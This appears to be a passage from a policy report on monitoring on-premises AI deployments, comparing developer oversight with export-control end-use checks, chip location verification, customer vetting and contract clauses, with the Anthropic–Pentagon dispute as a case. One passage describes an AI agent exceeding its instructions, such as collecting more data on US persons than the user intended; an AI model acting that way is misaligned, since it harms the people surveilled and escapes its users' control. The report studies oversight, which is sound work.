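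OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work in late February 2026 and gave oversight as a reason for limiting it to the cloud. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI itself runs the safety systems around the model, which will let it "independently verify" that the Department keeps to the agreed limits, partly by running and updating classifiers. OpenAI will not put models on edge devices (hardware in the field) because they could be used there in autonomous weapons. OpenAI staff with security clearances will also stay involved. OpenAI contrasts this approach with that of developers that rely mainly on usage policies, a description that fits the California court's findings about Claude Gov well.

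Claude Gov also involves cloud suppliers, so cloud hosting cannot explain any ability OpenAI has kept to see how its models are used. That ability would have to come from running the safety systems, and it is uncertain how much those systems let OpenAI verify. A classifier may detect a request to guide a weapon, but a request to match names with addresses can look the same in a lawful investigation and in mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo that the California court describes. Amodei was writing about a rival, and OpenAI was describing a system it had only just agreed to build, so neither statement is good evidence of how the checks have worked in practice.

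The relationship has grown since. On 2 March OpenAI announced additional contract language on domestic surveillance. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work. A week later, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a contract document that sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the language and that the signed agreement omits it. A government lawyer told Biddle that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement within hours. AWS also now offers OpenAI's models in AI Factories. These are data-centre machines, so OpenAI's worry about devices in the field hardly applies to them, but its argument for running and updating its own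 classifiers still applies.

A developer can keep the controls and still promise to use them as the customer wishes. Google's classified agreement of April 2026 commits it to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "affirms it can't veto usage", as quoted by Fortune (2026). An assessor therefore has to check the contract as well as the architecture before marking a power as kept.

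### What the developer can still learn

A developer that cannot read prompts still receives some information about a deployment, most of it through ordinary business.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Who pays, how much capacity they buy, sudden growth | What the model does; under a fixed fee, not even how much it does |
| Token counts (units of text processed) | Busy hours, unusual volume, far more text going in than coming out | Whether the work is legitimate, or who is doing it if the count is a total |
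| Update requests | Which version the customer runs, what it wants changed | Use of a version that the customer is happy with |
| Support tickets | Refusals and faults that annoy honest users | Misuse that works |
| Victims' reports | Real harm, the attacker's tools and network addresses | Usually, which model the attacker used |

Token counts look the most promising, because their pattern helped to expose the 2025 espionage campaign, but a total for a whole customer is nearly useless for detecting a single misuser. Suppose a bank has 20,000 employees who each send 50 requests a day, for a total of a million. If one of them sends 2,000 requests to plan an attack, the bank's total rises by 0.2%, which nobody would notice, but that employee's count is 40 times the normal level. A developer that can negotiate for only one statistic should therefore ask for usage by user, under pseudonyms if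 necessary.

Support tickets mostly come from people whom the safeguards have wrongly stopped. In 2025, for example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic found out and worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A user who gets working malware from a model has no reason to file a ticket. Update requests can be more informative. A customer that asks for a model with very few refusals may be planning to misuse it, though it may only be tired of false alarms.

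Victims' reports are much less useful when the model runs on the customer's hardware. After the tip about pro-Russian radio propaganda, Anthropic could search its own records and find the account. With an on-premises model, it would have to ask each customer to search their records, including the customer responsible.

Developers also hear from partners about how their models are used, but acting on that information can be risky. An Anthropic executive asked one of the Department's software suppliers about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the supplier was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but the Department still cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company. A developer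 with no right to ask about use may lose the customer even if it asks politely.

### Four sources of misuse

How much these losses matter depends on who is misusing the model. If the customer is dishonest, the organisation itself wants the forbidden use. Even if its logs are perfect, the people who read them work for it, so anything that the table assigns to the customer is effectively lost and only outside checks help. The Department of War was not dishonest in this sense, since it objected to Anthropic's restrictions openly. A customer that signed the same restrictions and quietly ignored them would have been much harder to deal with, because Anthropic had no direct means of noticing.

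A rogue employee misuses the model against the customer's wishes. The customer wants to catch this person and is better placed to do so than the developer, because it knows the employee's name, job and working hours, whereas a developer hosting the model may see only the company's API key. However, the developer may not learn of the misuse, because a customer that has quietly dismissed someone has little reason to report it.

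An intruder using the customer's system is harder for the customer to find, since the logs point to an innocent employee. Moving the model on site can reduce this risk, because a stolen API key, like those the French-speaking activist used, is much less useful if the model accepts requests only from inside the building. But an intruder who is already in the network gets a capable model next to the company's files. If the same intruder is inside five companies, nobody can compare activity across them to discover it.

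An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, can also exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm. For example, Anthropic warned the Department during their negotiations that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Vetting does not help, because the user is honest. The customer needs records of what the agent did as well as what it wrote, and has good reason to keep them. The important loss is the chance to learn from such incidents across customers. If the fault lies in the model, it may recur at every site that runs the same version, and each customer may treat it as a local accident.

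### The argument that little is lost

Vetting customers can partly make up for the lost oversight. On-premises systems have few customers, mostly banks, state companies and government departments, and the developer or its cloud partner can investigate each one before installing anything. This guards well against anonymous criminals, who cannot easily buy an AI Factory, but less well against misuse by people inside a vetted organisation. One customer may have 20,000 users whom the developer has never checked, and AWS lets several organisations share a factory. Vetting also happens before the customer has done anything, and the developer's judgement can go out of date as quickly as the Department's judgement of Anthropic did. The Department investigated Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and within two years was calling it a threat to national security.

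The seller can add that these customers already monitor their own staff, often because regulators require it. This is largely right for rogue employees, and an assessor who counts all hosted monitoring as lost in such cases is exaggerating. But internal monitoring does not address dishonest customers or replace comparison across customers. The Claude Gov risk scores also show that a customer's records can exist for years without the developer being able to learn from them.

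The most serious argument is that capable open-weight models exist anyway. An organisation with its own data centre and bad intentions can download one today and run it unmonitored, so a weakly monitored Claude adds only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference was evidently worth something to the Department of War, whose secretary praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" while threatening to ban it. The argument also holds only if the misuser is free to choose a model. A rogue employee or an intruder uses whatever model the company has connected to its files and systems, and an agent that oversteps does so with the access the company gave it.

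Anthropic's retention rules are a reasonable guide to when on-premises deployment sacrifices little oversight. Little is lost when a customer already has zero data retention, which Anthropic still allows for most Claude models. For Fable and its other most capable models, Anthropic generally insists on storing traffic so that it can link requests. A developer that considers such storage necessary for a model cannot also say that little is lost when the model runs on site and nobody outside the customer can examine its traffic.

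## How export-control authorities check the end use of dual-use goods

Governments have dealt with a similar problem for decades in controlling exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that cuts parts for water pumps may also be able to cut parts for missiles. Banning all foreign sales of such goods would hurt the exporting country's industry, so governments license the sales that worry them and then try to find out whether buyers use the goods as promised. Their main tool is the end-use check, an official enquiry into who is using or will use an exported good, and for what. Export officials can cut a company off from much of a country's technology, which no AI developer can do, so their record is a useful guide to how much a developer could hope to achieve by copying them.

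### One sale through the US system

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a rack of servers with advanced AI chips to an energy company in Brazil. The sale falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

The manufacturer first classifies the servers. Computers that contain advanced AI chips are classified as 4A090. This classification, the destination and the buyer determine whether the sale needs a licence. This sale needs one because of a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", where a buyer may pass the goods to someone who could not have bought them directly. If the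 buyer had a Chinese parent company, the manufacturer would have needed a licence even before this rule, according to guidance from the Bureau (2026).

The manufacturer may also need a signed statement from the buyer about who will use the servers and for what. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) reproduces typical wording from the machine tool industry, in which the buyer promises to use the machine only for civil purposes and not to resell or move it without the supplier's written consent.

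An exporter who has obtained an end-use statement must still watch for signs that it may be false. The US regulations call these signs red flags and list examples, such as a buyer whose business does not fit the product, a buyer who declines routine installation, or a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. An exporter who deliberately avoids learning the truth can be as liable as one who knew it.

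A licensing officer then reviews the application, validating the name and address of every party and confirming that the item's description matches its number (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also order a pre-licence check, in which someone visits the buyer before BIS decides. These visits are rare. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 54 in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every visit.

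If BIS approves the sale, it can attach conditions. For example, its January 2026 rule on selling certain AI chips to China requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of that product's US sales, according to the Federal Register (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, adds that the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in certain countries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends that BIS consult the other agencies that review an application before it changes or removes conditions. BIS replied that the conditions it had removed were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

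Once the servers are in Brazil, BIS may carry out a post-shipment verification. A specialist picks the shipment from trade records and intelligence, notifies the foreign government or the company, and asks an export control officer to visit. The officer checks that the servers are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes three possible ratings:

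| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | Signs of unauthorised use, diversion or another breach | Put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found | Put the parties on the watch list and consider them for the public Unverified List |

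A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but its suppliers cannot use licence exceptions and need a signed statement from it before they ship anything that requires no licence. The Entity List is much harsher, because exporters usually need a licence to sell a listed company even ordinary goods. BIS granted only 16 new licences in the last three quarters of 2025. Under the previous administration it granted more than 2,100, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, so how severe a listing is depends heavily on who decides the applications.

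The exporter can be punished too. In testimony to Congress, Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, gave the maximum civil penalty as about $374,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher, and argued that this is too low to deter. On a large sale with a 20% profit margin, the maximum fine is ten times the profit. A company that cared only about money would therefore be deterred only if it expected to be caught, and fined the maximum, more than one time in ten. (This ignores criminal charges, which frighten executives more than fines do.)

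### How many checks, and what they find

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, including 1,786 post-shipment verifications. Export control officers based at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of all the checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were only 12 such officers in June 2025, which works out at about 135 checks each for the year. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress to pay for 65 and described enforcement resources as "spread too thin".

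Other American officials carry out the remaining checks, and they may have a conflict of interest. In a report on firearms exports, GAO noted that trade-promotion staff might introduce a foreign distributor to American sellers and later have to inspect that distributor. A cloud company that sells a customer an on-site system and then checks how the customer uses it would be in a similar position.

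The enforcement summary in BIS's annual report does not break the 1,840 checks down by result, but the audit of Russia-related checks does so for an earlier and narrower set. Of 676 checks in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, 544 were favourable, 38 were unfavourable because officers found a breach, and 94 were unverified because officers did not complete them.

The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for defence exports. In the 2025 fiscal year it started checks on more than 390 export authorisations or applications in 82 countries, and 27% of the cases it closed were unfavourable, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The BIS figure is 6%, but Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, and refusal was the most common reason for an unfavourable result, with 55 cases. Adding the unverified BIS checks to the unfavourable ones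 raises the BIS figure to about 20%. Neither programme's figures show how common misuse is among all buyers, because officials choose cases that look suspicious.

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation 2021/821, gives member states a common list of controlled goods and common licensing rules, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce them. The EU has no inspectors who visit foreign buyers. An individual licence normally requires an end-use statement. A provision unusually relevant to AI can require a licence for cyber-surveillance tools that are not on the list if they may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, so the control depends on the expected use as well as the technical description.

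Germany has had a system of post-shipment controls since 2015, but it covers weapons such as small arms, not ordinary dual-use goods. Its main strength is that the recipient must agree to possible visits in the end-use certificate before Germany approves the export, when the recipient still wants something from the seller. A developer that wants the right to audit a customer would likewise be wise to secure it before delivering the model.

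### What the audits found

Officials check a tiny share of exports. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification. This is about one in 10,000, although the total includes many harmless goods that don't need inspection.

Because BIS checks so few shipments, its chance of checking a diverted one depends heavily on how it chooses them. Suppose a smuggler diverts 100 shipments. If BIS picks shipments at random, at the 2024 rate of 0.0097%, the chance that it picks at least one of the smuggler's is 1 − (1 − 0.000097)¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. If targeting makes each of those shipments 100 times as likely to be picked, the chance rises to about 62%.

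The Russia audit found that the targeting of checks was haphazard. Most of the specialists interviewed did not indicate that they used BIS's guidelines for choosing high-risk shipments, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched for shipments that were 12 months old, while another searched for shipments up to five years old. The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. The auditors concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

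BIS was also careless with the results. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the case system. For seven of these, staff could not find supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. In 15 of the 94 unverified checks, BIS never added the parties to the watch list, and it took 706 days to add one party. Another company had not responded and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be based. An officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

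The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published seven weeks later, found similar problems with China and Hong Kong. Of 642 verifications selected over five years, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers learned this from the auditors, partly because the software could not flag overdue checks. GAO has also criticised the State Department's follow-up on arms transfers because the department could not show that it had determined whether most known incidents met the legal criteria for reporting to Congress.

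These failures suggest that a developer should budget for following up its checks as well as making them, since an audit right would achieve little if nobody read the reports. They do not show that end-use checks are useless, and BIS agreed with most of the recommendations.

### When the host government controls the visit

Under an end-use agreement between the United States and China, American officers need the Chinese government's approval to visit a factory in China, and they must visit within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, they can often visit up to five years after shipment. A check is therefore unlikely to catch a buyer in China that waits seven months before passing on a machine.

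In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the consequences of delayed checks more serious. It put 31 Chinese parties, including the memory-chip maker YMTC (Export Compliance Daily, 2022), on the Unverified List because it could not complete checks on them for reasons outside the US government's control (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). Under a new two-step policy, BIS starts the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a check has not happened within 60 days of the request. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

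This policy can punish a company for its government's actions, even when the company is willing to show an American officer around. But the threat gives the company a strong reason to press its government to allow the visit, and BIS has no other easy way to create that incentive.

The figures are consistent with the threat having worked. The US fiscal year starts in October, so the policy began almost exactly with fiscal year 2023:

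| Fiscal year | Verifications selected, China and Hong Kong | Share of all exports there |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 0.0054% |
| 2021 | 84 | 0.0041% |
| 2022 | 62 | 0.0031% |
| 2023 | 238 | 0.0125% |
| 2024 | 174 | 0.0097% |

The number nearly quadrupled in one year. The policy probably does not explain the whole increase, because BIS introduced major new chip controls on the same day and China lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter. BIS later removed 27 companies from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to the legal alert *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. Companies do seem to arrange inspections when they would otherwise lose their suppliers.

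### Smuggled chips and paper promises

AI chips are a good test of end-user statements because they are valuable, portable and in high demand in places where the US restricts them. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive and board member of Super Micro. BIS describes the case as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever, though it had not reached a verdict when BIS published its account. Peters also cites recent indictments for chip smuggling in Texas and Florida.

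If the charges are true, the paperwork failed predictably, because a promise not to resell does not stop a buyer that was set up to resell. The alleged role of a senior insider is more troubling, because the US system relies on the exporter to notice warning signs and cannot work if the person best placed to notice them is part of the scheme. A developer that relies on a cloud company or reseller to vet on-site customers could face the same problem.

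A signed statement makes a lie easier to prove once someone discovers the diversion, and it can discourage an ordinary company from a careless resale. But it does not show where the servers are. Officials' decision to require licences for advanced chips in five more countries suggests they no longer thought private assurances from buyers there were enough.

### Controls built into the product

Makers of machine tools have supplemented paper checks with a control built into the machine. Mazak, a Japanese manufacturer, fits its new machines with relocation detectors that keep a machine from restarting if anyone moves it, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. The Japanese industry's notice to users warns that strong vibration can also trigger a lock.

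DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a more elaborate procedure for the company's machines. Before installation, authorised staff register the GPS position of the intended site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a second GPS reading on site, and the machine can be activated only if the two positions match. After an unauthorised move, the machine stays deactivated.

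A lock of this kind makes a buyer who has moved the machine call the manufacturer, whereas a post-shipment verification relies on an officer to pick the right machine out of millions of exports and persuade someone to open the door. The lock also burdens honest users, who may have to move a machine after a bankruptcy or to escape a natural disaster. The Japanese notice tells them to contact the supplier in such cases. The descriptions of these locks come from manufacturers and their trade press, so they are weak evidence of how well a lock would resist a buyer with good engineers and plenty of time.

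Something similar is possible for AI chips, though GPS often works poorly inside a data centre. The usual proposal is to time a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip cannot be farther away than

maximum distance = 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

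If a server in São Paulo gets a valid reply from a chip in 20 milliseconds, the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of it and so cannot be in China. A slow reply proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. The chip must sign its reply, since otherwise another computer in São Paulo could answer for a chip that had left the country. This check is similar to attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, but simpler.

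The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location verification for advanced chips that leave the United States. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location-verification software. Optional software is of limited use against smugglers because they would not choose to install it, but an honest data centre could use it to find stolen chips. An air-gapped site could not respond to an outside server, so verifying the location of its chips would require a trusted timing device inside the building or a visit from an inspector.

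### Rules on weights and remote access

The US briefly planned to control the export of some model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on 15 January, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers do not publish them. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework and would rescind it. BIS did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 rule, which also removed the classification number for weights, 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

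The control on weights was never enforced, so officials have no experience of checking compliance with it. A developer that installs a closed model at a foreign customer's site cannot currently rely on a US licence specific to weights for oversight. The ordinary rules on sanctioned buyers and forbidden military uses may still apply, and the chips running the model may need a licence even if the model does not.

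Brazil is on the new list, which affects Petrobras and Forlex because they are interested in running Claude on site. The rule exempts certain recipients with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. AWS might qualify because it operates the AI Factory, but officials could instead regard the Brazilian company as the end user. An assessor should ask which company the export paperwork names, since that company will have to answer to BIS if the hardware goes missing.

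The November 2026 rule also deals with customers who use chips without possessing them. Chinese companies could avoid a ban on buying the chips by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score around 15,800 each.

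The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts selling that much computing power to such companies, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Data centres that were already doing this had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between two buildings. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

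This is the closest export law has come to regulating a service instead of an object. It requires the operator to find out who its customers are and who owns them. But the test is still the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, so this part of the rule might cover a Chinese company that used the chips to study proteins but would not cover a Brazilian company that used the same chips to write ransomware.

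### What makes a check work, and what weights lack

End-use checks work best when there is an object that an officer can count, a known site where it should be, a right to enter that site and a penalty for refusing. China shows how much the last two matter, since visits were scarce until refusal became expensive. The smuggling cases show the importance of the first two, because a server that has left its rack has at least left a gap. Model weights lack some of these features however good the contract is:

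| Feature | Exported server | Sealed weights on site | Readable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable object | Yes, by serial number | The hardware can be counted; this covers the weights only while the seal holds | No, because a copy leaves the original in place |
| Known site | Yes, the delivery address | Yes, if the weights work only on that hardware | No, because the file can be anywhere |
| Right of entry | Through the host government | Only if the contract grants it | Only if the contract grants it, and a visit would prove little |
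| Penalty for refusal | Unverified List, then Entity List | Loss of updates and support, perhaps of the model itself | Loss of future models; the customer keeps the current one |

The fundamental difference between model weights and machine tools is that weights can be copied. If a customer secretly moves a machine tool out of its factory, an inspector can see that the tool is missing. A customer that copies a file of weights still has the original, so no inspection of its building can show that the weights haven't been copied and sent elsewhere. The copy is also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection can transfer in under 15 minutes.

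Export-style checks are most useful for vendor-operated systems and sealed weights, where the developer can track the model by tracking the hardware. The checks could confirm that the hardware is still in the right building, that nobody has opened it, and that the named customer still controls it. They are almost useless for readable weights, because the customer can run the model without the original hardware or the developer's help.

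Even for hardware, an end-use check shows who has an item much more reliably than what they do with it. An officer may find half-finished missile parts on the workshop floor near a machine tool, but the only evidence a model leaves is its logs, if the customer keeps them. The officer could find every server in Brazil in its rack, with the right serial number, and still not know whether an employee had used the model to plan a break-in the night before.

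## Vetting the customer, writing the contract and auditing the site

A developer can follow the export officials' sequence: identify the buyer, get its promises in writing, secure the right to visit, and only then let anyone install the hardware. Before installation, the customer has a reason to answer awkward questions.

The developer also has to decide who vets the customer. AWS earns money from selling AI Factories, so Anthropic should examine the evidence itself instead of accepting AWS's word that a customer has passed.

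### Before delivery

| What to establish | Evidence to ask for | What should stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Company records, traced up to the people or state in control | Nobody can trace the owner, or the owner could not have bought the model itself |
| Site | Address, lease, the name of whoever administers the machines, a visit | The customer refuses a visit, or the address belongs to a freight company |
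| Users | Numbers by department, contractors, every organisation that will share the hardware | The customer will not name an organisation that will have access |
| Uses | A written description that an auditor could compare with the logs | The developer prohibits the use, or it does not fit the customer's business |
| The customer's own monitoring | A sample log, the name of the person who reviews alerts, a past case | The logs cannot link a prompt to a person |

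Checking a customer's ownership takes care because control can pass down a chain of companies. Suppose a banned company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. The banned company's economic interest in the customer is only 36%, but it can probably outvote everyone else at both levels. A form listing only the customer's shareholders would include the holding company but not the banned one.

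A customer's description of how it will use the model has to be specific enough to exclude some uses. "Improving productivity" would cover almost any activity in the logs. If the customer writes "drafting replies to complaints, for 3,000 call-centre staff", a hundred sessions about scanning networks will stand out.

The customer's own monitoring deserves the most attention, because a developer that cannot see prompts will rarely learn of misuse that the customer misses. As a simple test, the customer's management can ask an employee to send a harmless prompt that should raise an alarm, without warning the security team. If nobody has noticed after a week, the developer cannot rely much on the customer's promise to report incidents, even if the promise is sincere.

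Customers sometimes have innocent reasons for refusing a check. The law may forbid a bank to show client data to outsiders, and a ministry may be unable to name its staff. The developer could then accept a substitute, such as an auditor with a security clearance. But if the customer refuses every outside check, the developer should not expect it to become more flexible after delivery. This matters most when the customer will be able to read the weights, because the developer cannot take them back if it has misjudged the customer.

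A customer may also ask for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows these for verified users doing certain security or life-sciences work. A developer that hosts the model can loosen safeguards for a single account, but when the model runs on the customer's hardware, the developer depends on the operator to limit the change to the verified users. The developer should find out whether the operator can do that before agreeing.

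This information goes out of date, so the contract should require the customer to report a new owner, a new site or a new organisation using the hardware, and should let the developer repeat the relevant checks.

### What a breach of each clause looks like

| Clause | What a breach looks like | Could the developer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | An employee plans a break-in, or the customer runs surveillance it promised not to | Rarely, unless a victim or an insider speaks up |
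| Named users | Colleagues share a login, or an unlisted contractor gets one | Only if it receives usage counts for each user |
| Log retention | The customer deletes logs early or never keeps them | At an audit, if it has an independent count to compare |
| Incident notice | The customer dismisses the culprit and tells nobody | Seldom, and usually late, through the press or a court case |
| Audit rights | The customer delays or refuses a visit | Yes, at once |
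| Onward transfer | Another company uses the model, or a copy of the weights leaves the site | Missing hardware, yes; a copied file, only if it surfaces |
| Suspension | The customer keeps running the model after an order to stop | Yes if a vendor operates the machines; otherwise perhaps not |
| Return or destruction | The customer certifies that it has deleted the weights but keeps a copy | Almost never, if the weights are readable |

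Refusing an audit is the only breach in the table that the developer is sure to notice. It should therefore carry its own penalty, as blocking an inspection does under US export controls, without the developer having to prove that anyone misused the model. For example, a developer could withhold new models once a customer has delayed an audit by 30 days and end the contract after 60. These penalties would discourage customers from refusing audits, though they would not reveal what a customer was hiding.

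### Permitted uses in real contracts

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. The policy covers customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers, so it presumably also covers an AI Factory. Among other things, it bans breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorisation, designing weapons and tracking people without their consent. Anthropic enforces the policy through monitoring and suspension, but on a customer's site, AWS or the customer would have to do most of this.

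Many of the bans depend on facts that do not appear in a conversation. A request to find weaknesses in a company's network may look the same whether or not the company has agreed to the test. An auditor with a complete log would still need to see the company's letter of authorisation, so the contract should require the customer to keep these letters with the logs.

Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses are easier to check because they govern what the customer does with an output, which leaves evidence in its ordinary business records. If a bank uses Claude to approve or refuse loans, a qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must review it, and the bank must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review in a few cases that favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loans. An auditor could pull a hundred loan files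 and look for the reviewer's name and the notice to the applicant without reading any prompts. Similar rules cover legal advice to individuals and industrial equipment that could injure people, which may matter to Forlex and Petrobras.

The French developer Mistral AI, by contrast, exempts its open models, and any products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, from its *Usage Policy* (2025). On-site customers must still obey the law and their contracts, and Mistral AI's terms for customer infrastructure (2026) keep audio products such as voice cloning subject to the usage policy. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) also let customers switch off output filters, and make those who do so solely responsible for the results.

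Mistral AI may not want to make rules it cannot enforce. This is at least candid, and it keeps an assessor from giving credit for a policy that nobody applies. But it may also leave Mistral AI with no grounds to object to a harmful use that is legal where the customer operates.

Open-weight licences can be looser still. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) allows people to use, copy and alter a model "without restriction", but withholds these rights from companies with monthly revenue above $20 million. This condition protects Mistral AI's sales and does not address misuse, so a small criminal group could comply with it. A large company could also break it in private.

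### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

A customer may openly reject a restriction, as the Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic. In autumn 2025, the Department demanded a clause that would have let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the Department's contracts for AI services.

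Anthropic's policy for the Department already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Department's terms, then announced the supply-chain designation that evening.

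The two courts that ruled on the designations disagreed about the Department's motives. The California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the Department was free to choose another supplier. The majority in the Washington appeals court thought the Department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

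Under either ruling, a government that dislikes one developer's restrictions can buy from another, and other developers were willing to sell. The OpenAI contract allows use "for all lawful purposes". Its limit on autonomous weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it adds little to rules that already bind the Department. OpenAI says the contract locks in those rules as they stand today, which would matter if the Department later relaxed them. Google's agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios reported that Alex Turner of Google DeepMind said the deal relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

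A developer that permits every lawful use leaves the customer's lawyers to decide what counts as misuse. A contract that bans only intentional misuse can also make a breach very hard to prove. Under the language OpenAI added in March, its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". A log may show that an analyst looked up 500 Americans, but it is much less likely to show whether the analyst intended to surveil them or was following a foreign suspect's contacts.

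A developer that wants to allow exceptions should list them in the contract, so that the customer doesn't have to call for permission during an emergency. According to a Department official, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the official described it as a demand for an approval role in military operations.

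### What is left of a restriction that nobody can check

Such a restriction still affects customers who keep their promises. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or turn Claude off, so the Department could have agreed to the two bans and ignored them with little risk. Instead it spent months trying to remove them, which suggests that its officials expected to have to obey them. But the appeals court noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, so the Department may have worried more about the model's refusals than about the contract.

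The restriction also gives the developer grounds to act if it learns of a breach some other way. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government violated the terms. Since an insider would probably be the one to report a breach, the contract should name someone at the developer whom the customer's employees can contact, and forbid the customer from punishing them for doing so.

A contract clause that can't be checked does almost nothing to stop a customer that intends to cheat and whose staff keep quiet. An assessor should therefore count it as a control on honest customers only. Insisting on such a clause can also be costly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

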